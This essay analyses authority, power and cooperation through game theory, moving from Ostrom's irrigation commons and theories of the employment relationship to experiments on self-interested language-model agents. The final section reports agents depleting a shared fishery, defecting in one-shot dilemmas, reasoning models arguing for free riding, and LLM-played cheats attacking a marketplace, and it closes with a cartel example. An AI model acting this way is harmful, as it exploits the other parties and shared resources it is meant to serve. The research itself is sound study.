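| Situation | Upstream farmer's gain | Downstream farmer's gain |
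|---|---|---|
| She repairs the channel alone | 40 | 0 |
| Both repair it and share the water | 50 | 10 |
| A concrete dam makes repairs unnecessary | 100 | 0 |

She could still cheat after he has done his share. Taking all the water would earn her 80 once, but he would stay home from then on and she would drop back to 40 a season. Keeping the agreement is at least as good for her if the continuation probability is 0.75 or more. The agreement needs no ruler, but it depends on her need for his labour. In the last row, an aid agency has built a dam that needs no upkeep. The channel carries as much water as when both farmers repaired it, but the downstream farmer loses his share because she no longer needs his labour.

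Evidence from Nepal fits this account. Farmers there commonly build dams out of mud, trees and stones, while aid agencies have paid for better engineering on government systems. Ostrom reports Wai Fung Lam's 1998 comparison of 150 irrigation systems. Those that farmers governed were in better condition, supplied more water and produced more crops, and they tended to share water more fairly. The form of governance explained more of the difference than size, terrain or the number of farmers. However, nobody assigned systems to farmers or officials at random. Most of the farmers also owned less than a hectare, so Nepal offers better evidence about unequal positions on a channel than about landlords and their tenants.

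Wealthy members can help or obstruct such agreements. In Ostrom's account, they often speed up organisation if they suffer from overuse as much as everyone else, because they have the means to do much of the work. Members who can easily earn a living elsewhere may use up the resource and move on, or block rules that would make them cut back.

### A say in the rules and a watch on the monitors

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom had already drawn eight design principles from long-lasting institutions for shared resources. Several of them limit power. Most people affected by the everyday rules can take part in changing them. Monitors are either users or accountable to the users, and penalties start small and grow with the seriousness and frequency of the breaches. Members can settle disputes cheaply, and outside governments leave them free to organise.

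A water master who must face the farmers at a meeting has less room to favour her friends, but she also needs a reason to do the job. In a game-theoretic model of irrigation by Franz Weissing and Ostrom, farmers keep theft in check only if monitors gain enough from catching thieves to make watching worthwhile. In other equilibria of the model, monitoring is useless or even harmful. Taking turns drawing water can help, because the farmer whose turn is next has her own reason to watch the one before her.

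The principle that outsiders should leave members free to organise implies that local agreement can depend heavily on the state. If a farmer who loses a vote can get an official to overturn the result, the others have less reason to spend time making rules. Ostrom accepts that larger governments can also help by providing information, courts and support for local enforcement. Self-government in her cases usually means that users make many of the rules while still living under a state.

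### How many people must agree?

People seldom gain equally from a new rule. In Ostrom's theory, member i compares the benefit of the new rule, BNᵢ, with the benefit of the old one, BOᵢ. She supports the change if

BNᵢ − BOᵢ > C1ᵢ + C2ᵢ + C3ᵢ

where the three costs are those of negotiating the rule, adjusting to it and maintaining it. A rule becomes feasible when this condition holds for every member of some group large enough to adopt it. That group could be one leader, a majority or everyone.

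In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people should have to agree before a group makes a decision. Requiring more people to agree lowers each person's risk of being on the losing side, but bargaining takes longer. A person choosing a voting rule would want to minimize the combined burden of that risk and the bargaining.

Suppose an irrigation society has ten members, and k of them must approve each decision. Negotiation costs each member k²/12 sacks of rice. Any member is equally likely to be left out of the winning group, so the chance of losing is (10 − k)/10. The best rule depends on how much a loser loses:

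| Votes required | Cost of negotiating | Total if a loser loses 10 sacks | Total if a loser loses 20 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

A simple majority is best here for ordinary decisions, and unanimity is best for decisions that could ruin someone. Buchanan and Tullock saw a majority as one point on a scale of how many people must agree, with no special status.

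The calculation changes if members know who will lose. Suppose the downstream farmer is always the one left out, and the landowner never is. With 10 sacks at stake, she loses 13 sacks per decision under majority rule (10 from the decision itself and 3 from negotiation) and 8.3 under unanimity. The landowner prefers a rule that lets him decide alone. They will disagree about the voting rule for the same reason they disagree about water. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis had little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which already has the advantage when people write the constitution.

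Requiring unanimity stops anyone from imposing a rule on the weak, but it also lets the strong veto any change that would leave them with less than they already have. Suppose the upstream farmer harvests 20 sacks and the other nine harvest 8 each. A rotation would give everyone 12, raising the total from 92 to 120. She will block it unless the others give her at least 8 sacks to make up for her loss. They can do this and still benefit, since together they gain 36, but she keeps her lead. A downstream farmer can also hold out for extra sacks, but if the talks fail, he is left with 8 while she still has 20.

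Under majority rule, the nine can vote for the rotation without paying her. She may then leave her gate open, because the vote doesn't give them the power to close it.

### Law without a central force

*What Is Law?* (2012), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, addresses this enforcement problem. In their model, ordinary people do all the punishing. Each has her own idea of what counts as a wrong, so she can't predict whether others will join her in punishing an act she considers wrong. An institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not removes that uncertainty, even if it has no power to punish anyone.

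The main setting is a seller who deals with two buyers. Suppose he earns 10 a season from each and can gain 15 by cheating one of them. If only the victim boycotts him for a season, he loses 10 and still comes out 5 ahead. If both buyers do, he loses 20 and ends up 5 behind. But when he delivers late and blames the weather, the victim calls it cheating, the other buyer isn't sure, and the boycott fails. If the buyers share a rule that delivery after a certain day is a breach, whatever the weather, they both know when to boycott.

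The buyer who wasn't cheated also needs a reason to give up a season's trade. If trade with an honest seller is worth 4 a season to her, she loses 4 now by joining the boycott. If shared punishment would break down if she didn't join, leaving her with no trade worth having, she does at least as well by joining when the continuation probability is 0.5 or more. The rules must also be close enough to her own sense of what is wrong, or she might prefer to see them fail.

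Hadfield and Weingast use these needs to explain familiar features of law. People can coordinate only on rules that are public, clear, stable and consistent, and they are more willing to support rules that apply generally and come from an impartial process. A group can have all this without paying a central punisher. Medieval Iceland, a well-known example, had courts and an official who recited the law but no executive to carry out judgments.

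In the model, many weak parties can restrain a strong one, as Emerson expected of coalitions, but only if they jointly control something he needs. If cheating earned the seller 25, a boycott by both buyers, which costs him 20, would no longer deter him. Decentralised law may also fail to protect anyone whose help in punishing isn't necessary. If a third buyer were added to the original example, the first two could still protect each other by boycotting together. They could keep a rule under which cheating the third is no offence, and her own boycott would cost him only 10, too little to deter him.

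### Consent given under threat

Even a unanimous agreement may be little more than the result of a threat. If the upstream farmer says she will drain the channel unless the others promise her 20 sacks, all ten may sign, much as Moe's robbery victim hands over the wallet. Their signatures do not show that she had any right to make the threat.

Ostrom's theory allows for this. She notes that a winning coalition can adopt rules that favour its own members and impose losses on everybody else, but that people resist rules that hurt them, which limits this in practice. Suppose a harsh rule gives the coalition 60 and requires 30 in guarding, while a milder one gives it 45 and requires 5. A coalition that pays its own guards nets 30 from the harsh rule and 40 from the milder one, so it has a selfish reason to be moderate. If an outside government pays the guards, the coalition gains more from the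 harsh rule. State support can therefore help enforce unfair agreements that favour a community's strongest members, as well as fair ones.

Supporters of rules can also reply that even an agreement made under pressure limits the strong party later. Once everyone knows that she is entitled to 20 sacks, they can all see when she takes 25, and they have the shared standard that Hadfield and Weingast's punishers need. This reply is convincing only if the others can do something about the extra 5. One way to judge whether a threat is holding an existing agreement in place is to ask whether the others would immediately demand new terms if the threat disappeared.

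### Villages, offices and police departments

Ostrom and her colleagues developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, a common set of variables for comparing how people interact under rules. In *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach*, Kim calls it an excellent tool for communities and accepts that it includes authority. But he argues that it gives no specific blueprint for how collective action arises inside centralised governments and organisations.

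Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), presents a framework intended to cover private firms, legislatures and government agencies as well as communities. It describes a situation by its participants, the positions they hold, the actions open to each, their information, the outcomes, and the costs and benefits. These are also the parts of a formal game. The framework can describe unequal power as positions with different actions, as when a manager may dismiss a clerk but the clerk may not dismiss the manager.

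She also studied public agencies. In the 1970s she and her colleagues examined police services in 80 American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge the many small departments. They found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services, and that the most efficient ones produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments. But the best degree of centralisation depended on the service, and radio communication and crime laboratories worked better with only a few providers.

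These replies answer the charge that the framework can't describe a hierarchy. They do less to answer Kim's request for a blueprint, because a list of variables doesn't predict when a clerk will obey. Ostrom separates a framework, which names the variables, from theories and models, which make specific claims about them. The police studies mostly compare departments that are independent of one another, and a department that served a town badly could lose its contract or see residents move away. But when a sergeant gives an officer an order, the two haven't negotiated it, and the officer may follow it without asking what he will get in return.

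## Is authority anything more than a bargain?

Economists have argued about authority since the 1930s, mostly the authority of employers over workers. Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker inside a company moves from department Y to department X because somebody orders him to, not because X pays more, as price theory would predict.

Coase considered whether people like being directed. If they did, they would accept lower pay to work under a boss, but most seem to value independence. If bosses enjoyed command for its own sake, they would pay to give orders, but most earn money by it. He concluded that firms exist because using prices has a cost, since people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to obey the employer's directions, within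 limits, in return for pay. A contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, which Coase notes the law would not enforce.

An exchange therefore creates authority, which then replaces exchange from day to day. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz concluded that the employer has no special power. A customer has no authority over her grocer when she asks for tuna instead of bread, and they saw no difference when an employer asks a typist to type a letter instead of doing some filing. If the typist refuses, the employer can stop dealing with her or sue her, just as the customer can with the grocer.

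### Courts and specialised machines

Williamson (2005), in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?*, gives a legal reason to treat orders differently from offers. A court will hear a buyer's claim for damages when an independent supplier delivers late, but it will refuse to hear a dispute over late delivery between two divisions of the same company, even when the technical question is identical. Senior managers therefore make the final decision. Williamson calls this power fiat, and separate firms do not have it over each other.

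This reply works well for divisions of a company but less well for individual workers. They can still go to court over unpaid wages, for example, and can always resign.

Williamson also emphasises assets that lose value when their owner changes partners. Suppose a workshop spends 100 on a machine that makes parts for one manufacturer, and the machine would be worth 20 to anyone else. Once the workshop has bought it, the manufacturer can threaten to leave unless the workshop lowers the price of the parts. The workshop can make a similar threat if the manufacturer has no other source of parts. A grocer and a customer have no such hold over each other, because each can easily replace the other.

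Putting the workshop and the manufacturer under one owner lets someone settle these disputes by deciding them. Williamson still regards the firm as a last resort, because incentives weaken and administration grows once a transaction moves inside it. His argument explains why two parties that depend on each other might want a common superior, but their dependence doesn't determine which of them will give the orders.

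### Buying a range of orders

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) modelled the employment contract mathematically. In a sales contract, the worker agrees to do one specified thing for a price, whereas in an employment contract she agrees to do anything within a certain range for a wage, and the employer chooses the task later, when he knows more. Simon asked when both sides would prefer an employment contract and what limits they would put on the employer's choice.

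Suppose a landowner hires a worker before he knows whether the season will be dry or wet, and the two are equally likely. In a dry season, clearing the irrigation channel is worth 100 to him and mending the flood bank is worth 20. In a wet season the values are reversed. Clearing the channel costs the worker 30 in effort and mending the bank costs 40. The table shows the joint gain, the value of the work minus its cost to her. The wage doesn't affect this total, because it only moves money between them.

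| Contract | Dry season | Wet season | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She clears the channel | 70 | −10 | 30 |
| She mends the bank | −20 | 60 | 20 |
| He chooses between the two | 70 | 60 | 65 |

If the employer and the worker split the gain equally, each gets 32.5 under the employment contract and 15 under the better of the fixed contracts. The worker accepts the employer's authority because he can pay her enough to make it worthwhile.

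A fixed contract can also be better. Suppose the more useful task is worth 60 in each season and the other 50, and mending the bank costs her 50. A contract to clear the channel then has an average gain of 25. If the landowner may choose, he will order her to mend the bank in wet seasons, since this gives him 10 more and he pays the same wage either way. But it costs her 20 more, so the average gain drops to 20. In general, the right to switch her from task A to task B increases the joint gain if

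v_B − v_A > c_B − c_A

where v is what each task is worth to the employer when he would make the switch, and c is what it costs the worker. Coase had described the same condition in words: the person supplying a service may not care which of several things she does, while the buyer cares a great deal.

The model also explains why authority has limits. Suppose the landowner could order the worker to stand in the floodwater at night and hold a gate open. In a wet season this is worth 110 to him and costs her 200. He would give the order, because 110 is more than 100, and the average joint gain would drop from 65 to −10. No wage could then make the job worthwhile for both of them, so they are better off excluding that order from the contract.

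With two tasks and two seasons, they could instead write down which task she will do in each season, but real jobs involve too many possibilities for that. The landowner could also wait for the rain and then hire somebody for whichever task he needs. Raith (2023), in *Employee or Contractor?*, argues that this would adapt to the weather just as well. An independent computer specialist, for example, will also work on the database instead of the website if the client wants. Raith sees the important difference as being that a contractor may decline the work or ask for more money, whereas an employee has promised to be available at an agreed wage.

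### Obeying on a bad day

The law won't force an employee to keep that promise, so Raith assumes that the employer's only sanction is dismissal. An example shows how the threat of dismissal can be enough. Suppose a day's work is worth 100 to the employer. It costs the worker 20, 50 or 110, each equally likely on any given day, and only she knows which.

If he hires her by the day, his best offer is 50. She works two days in three, and he earns 50 on each day she works. If he offered 110, she would come every day, but he would lose 10 each time. At 20, she would come only one day in three.

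If he employs her, she has to come every day, at an average cost to her of 60. Suppose the job has a 0.9 probability of continuing after each day, so it lasts nine more days on average, and she gets nothing from this employer if she loses it. A wage of 65 is then just enough to make her obey on a bad day. Obeying that day costs her 110 and she earns 65, a loss of 45. If she refuses, she loses a job worth 5 a day to her for nine more days, also 45. Raith calls the extra 5 an obedience wage premium. It shrinks as the relationship becomes more likely to continue.

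| Arrangement | Employer's average gain per day | Worker's average gain per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the day at 50 | 33.3 | 10 | 43.3 |
| Employed at 65 | 35 | 5 | 40 |

The employer prefers employment although it produces less in total. The loss comes from bad days, when the work burdens the worker more than it benefits him. He can't excuse her on those days alone, because he can't tell them from the others. Raith proves a general result of this kind and thinks it lends support to a claim going back to Karl Marx, that wage labour may be both exploitative and inefficient.

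Employers don't always want this authority. Suppose ten people can do the work and their costs vary independently. If the employer offers 20, the chance that at least one will accept is 98 per cent, and he earns about 79 a day without employing anybody. Raith gives Uber's drivers as an example. The employer depends less on each individual than before, so he has more power in Emerson's sense, even though he has given up the right to give orders.

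Raith's explanation of obedience answers Alchian and Demsetz's comparison of an employer to a grocer's customer. An employee who disobeys an order breaks an agreement and stands to lose future income, whereas a contractor who declines a job breaks no agreement. The employer can threaten to stop trading with the employee, just as a customer can with a grocer, but the employer's threat does much more damage.

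### Power in a competitive market

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis had built a theory of power on a similar difference. They called employment a contested exchange, because the employer buys the worker's time but still has to get effort out of her. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *The firm* explains that the contract does not cover how hard and how well the employee works, which is what the employer really cares about.

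Suppose a worker's best alternative to her job is worth 40 a month to her, and she would give up 10 a month to avoid working hard. At a wage of 50, she would lose nothing by being dismissed, so she has no reason to work hard. Now suppose a supervisor catches a slacking worker one month in four and dismisses her, and the job would otherwise last four more months on average. If the employer pays 60, the job is worth 10 a month more to her than the alternative, so she would lose 40 if dismissed. A one-in-four chance of losing 40 is an expected loss of 10, which equals the value of the effort she would save by slacking for a month, so she is just willing to work hard.

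Economists call this extra 10 a rent. CORE Econ gives it as a reason why firms do not pay the lowest wage they could. The rent also gives the employer power by Bowles's test, which is whether one side can threaten a sanction and the other can't. The worker loses 40 if he dismisses her, but he loses nothing if she resigns, because he can hire somebody else at 60, provided that others are waiting for the job. Bowles and Gintis expected others to be waiting even in a competitive market, because when all employers pay more than workers' next-best alternative, more people want jobs than can find them.

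The comparison with the grocer fails for the same reason. If competition has pushed the price of tuna down to what it costs him to supply it, he earns no rent from a customer and loses nothing when she leaves, so she can't use leaving as a threat. A customer who bought half his stock at a price well above cost could order him about too.

The employer can also use the power that the rent creates for things other than its original purpose. He pays the premium to get effort that he can only sometimes observe, but he can always see whether the worker has refused a direct order. She would therefore carry out a single order that cost her up to 40, even one outside her contract, such as polishing the manager's car. Emerson expected a dean's colleagues to prevent this. In a workplace without such colleagues, or without laws that protect her, the limits in Simon's contract may not restrain the employer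 in practice.

Bowles and Gintis showed that a bargain can contain power. The worker is better off with the job than without it, and she obeys because she wants to keep it. This contradicts Alchian and Demsetz, but it's still an exchange model.

### When the subordinate knows more

So far we have assumed that the employer knows which order he wants to give, but in a large organisation the person with the right to decide often knows less about the question than the subordinate who brings it to her. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A minister who signs whatever her officials put in front of her has only formal authority.

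A simplified version of their model shows why close supervision can backfire. A superior and a subordinate each decide how many of the office's problems to investigate. If the superior finds her own solution, she uses it, and it is worth 100 to her. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's solution if he has one. It is worth 80 to her, because he cares about slightly different things. If neither has investigated, nothing happens. If she investigates a share E of the problems and he investigates a share e, the average value to her is

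100E + 80e(1 − E)

The subordinate gains 10 whenever his own solution goes ahead, and his effort costs him 5e². He does best by choosing e = 1 − E, so the more she investigates, the less he does:

| Share she investigates | Share he investigates | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 |
| 25% | 75% | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 75% | 25% | 80 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

Checking a quarter or half of the problems is worse for her than checking none, even before counting her own time. If checking everything takes time worth 30, she is left with only 70, and she does better by leaving everything to him.

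The superior may still end up doing all the work. If she expects her subordinate to investigate nothing, her best choice is to investigate everything, which gives him no reason to start. If she expects him to investigate everything, she has no reason to interfere. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an office can get stuck with a superior who investigates everything and a subordinate who investigates nothing.

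The superior might promise not to interfere. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that such a promise can't be a binding contract, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Suppose the superior has left everything to the subordinate and then learns of a solution worth 100. Overruling him would gain her 20. If he then stops trying, she has to do all the investigating herself and gets 70 per problem from then on, instead of 80. Keeping the promise is at least as good for her if the probability that they go on to another problem together is two-thirds or more. Delegation then depends on reciprocity, even though one of them can command the other.

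Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, urgent decisions, lenient rules and having more than one boss. Public administration scholars study much of this as discretion, meaning officials' freedom to decide cases for themselves. In *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach*, Kim traces discretion partly to shortages of time and resources, which lead organisations to give some lower positions the final say. He also cites an argument he made with Justin Bullock in 2020, that organisations will survive the arrival of AI unless a single entity can process all information completely and at once. Until then, people or machines in lower positions will know things that those at the top do not.

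Kim treats discretion as a complication for game theory, but Aghion and Tirole had used game theory to analyse it more than twenty years earlier. Kim also places multi-agent systems and real bureaucracies with discretion at the same point between perfect centralisation and perfect decentralisation. This suggests that the two approaches are closer than his criticism implies.

His criticism is more persuasive about the motives of officials. The subordinate in the example cares only about whether his own solution goes ahead. An official may also have to decide whether an order is lawful or decent, and Kim mentions research on administrative evil, the harm people can do while carrying out their duties in an organisation. A model can include a payoff for refusing an unlawful or indecent order, but the modeller has to determine its size from evidence outside the model.

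### Obedience that nobody pays for

Forty years later, Simon (1991) asked why employees often work hard, when economists usually assume that people dislike work. The standard answer, that employees have agreed to accept the firm's orders, doesn't explain how the employer enforces the agreement or why many people do more than the minimum. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer sometimes follow their instructions exactly and do nothing else, which can nearly halt a business. Most organisations evidently depend on effort that nobody has ordered. Simon's explanation was that people come to identify with their organisation and take its goals as their own.

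Wage premiums explain some of that effort, since people want to keep a good job. They explain less when nobody could notice the difference. They also imply that obedience should weaken when a job is about to end. In Raith's model, an employee on her last day has no future wages to lose, so she should refuse any order she would not carry out for the day's pay alone. If people commonly work through a notice period much as before, something other than the premium is motivating them. That could be a sense of duty or the wish for a good reference, so the observation would not settle the question.

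Lawyers object to Simon's model for a different reason. Continental European law defines an employment contract as one that subordinates the employee to the employer, and Chaserant (2010), in *L'autorité ne fait pas le contrat de travail*, argues that the model does not describe this relationship. Using the mathematics of financial options, Chaserant shows that Simon's employment contract amounts to an ordinary purchase plus a call option, which is a right to buy something later on terms fixed now. The landowner has in effect bought the right to choose between two tasks. But a theatregoer whose ticket lets her choose between two performances has a similar right, and she is not the actors' employer.

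Authority can also work without any payment to the person who obeys. The water master on the irrigation channel pays nobody and has no weapon. Suppose the channel can properly water only one field a day, and two farmers share it. If they open their gates on different days, the one who goes first harvests 12 sacks and the other 8. If they open them on the same day, each harvests 3. The water master announces who goes first. The farmer she puts second would rather be first, but if he expects his neighbour to follow the timetable, he can expect 8 sacks if he obeys and 3 if he doesn't. His neighbour obeys for the same kind of reason.

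This is an equilibrium in which the water master has real power, since she decides who gets the extra 4 sacks. The farmers obey her because each expects the other to, not in exchange for something she provides. The only thing she gives them that she could withhold is the announcement itself. Game theory can therefore explain her authority, even though a model of exchange between ruler and ruled can't.

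The model does not explain why the farmers listen to the person who announces the timetable and not to somebody else. If a rival announced the opposite timetable, each farmer would want to follow whichever one he expected his neighbour to follow. An election, custom or a shared belief that she has the right to decide could create that expectation. Political theorists call such a right legitimacy. A modeller can treat it as a reason for the farmers' expectations, or represent a sense of duty by lowering their payoffs for disobedience. Either way, the model shows the effects of legitimacy but assumes that it already exists.

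Economists have explained much of authority as a bargain, especially in paid work. Their models explain why people accept a range of orders, why that range has limits, and why employees obey unwelcome orders when they could lose a good job. The models are much less useful for explaining why people follow orders because they think somebody is entitled to give them. If a police sergeant's officers obey only to keep their jobs, he has to watch them, and the department has to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere. If they also accept his right to command, he can leave them alone on patrol, but he may lose that acceptance by giving an order they consider illegitimate, even if their pay stays the same.

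## Which mechanisms make self-interested AI agents cooperate?

Researchers can instruct an AI agent to pursue only its score, whereas they cannot make a police officer care only about pay. Experiments with AI agents can therefore test how far rules and incentives sustain cooperation with little help from loyalty or a sense of duty.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that Borah later adapted by adding a boss or a king. Five agents, all run by the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so if the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the game ends. In two other versions, the agents share a pasture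 or a river.

The instructions encouraged neither greed nor restraint, but most groups exhausted the resource. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained the resource for the full 12 months. The best model, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of its runs.

Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor foresight. Survival improved when they asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the added instruction, which tells each agent the largest catch that everyone could take without shrinking the stock. The agents didn't have to calculate that limit themselves, so the improvement may owe little to moral reasoning. Ignorance seems to have been a smaller part of the problem in Ostrom's resource game, where telling people the best total had only a brief effect.

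Newer models are better at sustaining the fishery. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified version of it. The lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, compared with an average of about 13 per cent for the 13 models from 2024. The comparison is rough, because Rehm's agents could starve and drop out, which left more fish for the others. Groups with equal power also nearly always lasted in Borah's simulation, which suggests that equal agents can now often look after a shared resource without a ruler.

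### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Selfish agents that share a lake have a reason to limit their catch, since they will want fish next month. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that reason by having agents play social dilemmas only once, with instructions to maximise their own points. Five of the six model versions tested nearly always defected, including two that answered without reasoning at length first. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

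They used four dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
- In a public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise the lower bidder gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder gets the lower number minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, until both name 2.
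- In a trust game, the first player decides whether to make a large investment and the second whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate. If only the first does, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If neither does, both get 4.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. In theory, that is enough for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation in all four games.

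Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record, so strangers can punish a cheat. A record doesn't show why a player defected. If Ann defected against Bob, she may have been cheating him or punishing him for cheating somebody else. A player needs Bob's record to tell the difference, so one version of the mechanism also showed the records of past partners.

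A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose the plan in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. A player's payoffs are then:

| Player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 1 |
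| Cooperate directly | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too.

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between players. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then keeps 1 of the 3 points, less than the 2 from cooperating. The cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting in return. Cooperation is now the best choice whatever the partner does. The agents themselves wrote and voted on the mediators' plans and the contracts, and no agent had to delegate to a mediator or sign a contract.

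Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Reputation does so only with the fuller records, and both reputation and repetition need a high enough continuation probability. Universal defection usually remains an equilibrium too, so the proof does not predict what agents will do. The table uses average payoffs to show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from zero if everyone defected to 100 per cent if everyone cooperated.

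| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

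Cooperation fell sharply when partners varied, and extra information, which helps in theory, reduced it further. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models defected at high rates in the first round, so bad records built up quickly.

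The trust game is the only unequal game, because only the second player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. Repetition worked best in this game. The first player, who is more vulnerable, can still respond to a betrayal by investing less, which lowers the second player's payoff from 10 to 4.

Some of the difference between mechanisms came from the weaker models' mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but chose at random in order to stay unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever models score best. Under that pressure, the models achieved 99 per cent of the possible gain with repetition and almost exactly 100 per cent with either mediators or contracts. Without a mechanism, the same pressure reduced cooperation to 2 per cent.

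### Somebody has to collect the payment

In CoopEval, software transfers the points when a contract requires it. If a defector could refuse to hand over the points, the contract would not be binding and defecting would still earn 3. The mediator is also software and has no payoff of its own, so it needs no incentive, unlike the guard in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Repetition relies least on outsiders because the players punish each other.

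The proof also covers only outcomes that every player prefers, so it doesn't apply to a king who does better by taking everything. Contracts can still help some unequal pairs, because they allow payments. In Colnaghi and colleagues' helping game with a power gap of two-thirds, the stronger player loses 1 by helping and the weaker player gains 5, but his own help is worth too little to make up for her loss. If he pays her 3 each time she helps, both gain 2. But someone has to make him pay, and if she is the only one strong enough to do that, she could take the 3 without helping.

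### Contracts and punishment in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports a less favourable result for contracts. The experiment used a marketplace of 18 agents, all running the model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods and needs the other two. Making a unit costs 1, and consuming a needed unit is worth 3. An agent who receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

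Each market ran for 200 rounds. Programs that always cheat joined in three waves, until there were 16 of them in the last 50 rounds. The totals are for the average honest agent:

| Mechanism | How it works | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Completes the trade if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Software warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
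| Talk only | Agents negotiate and warn each other | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A cheat pays the victim 6 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a trust score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing costs 1, and a guilty cheat pays 5 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Spending 1 takes 3 from the target | 685 |

Contracts did worse than talk alone. Agents in the talk-only market already had the benefits of repetition, because they dealt with the same 7 to 9 neighbours and remembered how each had behaved. Contracts added delay, and agents made only 2,717 trades with them, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They rejected or ignored about 30 per cent of the contracts offered, and broke 21 per cent of those that came due. A CoopEval contract needs one vote and covers the whole game, whereas these traders had to negotiate a new contract for each deal.

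Ng and Shen ran each market only once, which makes small differences in the ranking unreliable. They also tested the mediated market against cheating agents played by a language model. The strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent. But the first attack raised gains by 14 per cent, which they attribute to the extra trade the attackers brought. Ordinary variation between runs could be as large as either effect.

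Paid punishment probably did poorly in part because agents lost a good deal by punishing each other. The paper attributes the result to agents leaving the punishing to others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as talk alone, yet it was already far behind before any cheats joined, at 189 after 50 rounds compared with 318 for talk alone.

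Ng and Shen also cite *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a public goods game where they could sanction others at their own expense. Conventional models contributed between 69 and 94 per cent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 27 and 63 per cent and argued for free riding. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished free riders partly out of anger, and a model that calculates its own advantage has no equivalent reason to pay to fine others. Newer models in CoopEval defected even without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning is not the only cause of selfish play.

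### A ban, and a ban with fines

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. Suppose two firms sell the same two goods, and the price of each good starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 for every unit sold. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If they compete, both sell both goods at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the good it makes for 40, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that broke this arrangement would gain 200 once, then lose about 356 a round if the other firm went back to selling both goods. Repeated interaction can therefore sustain a cartel, just as it can sustain a fishery.

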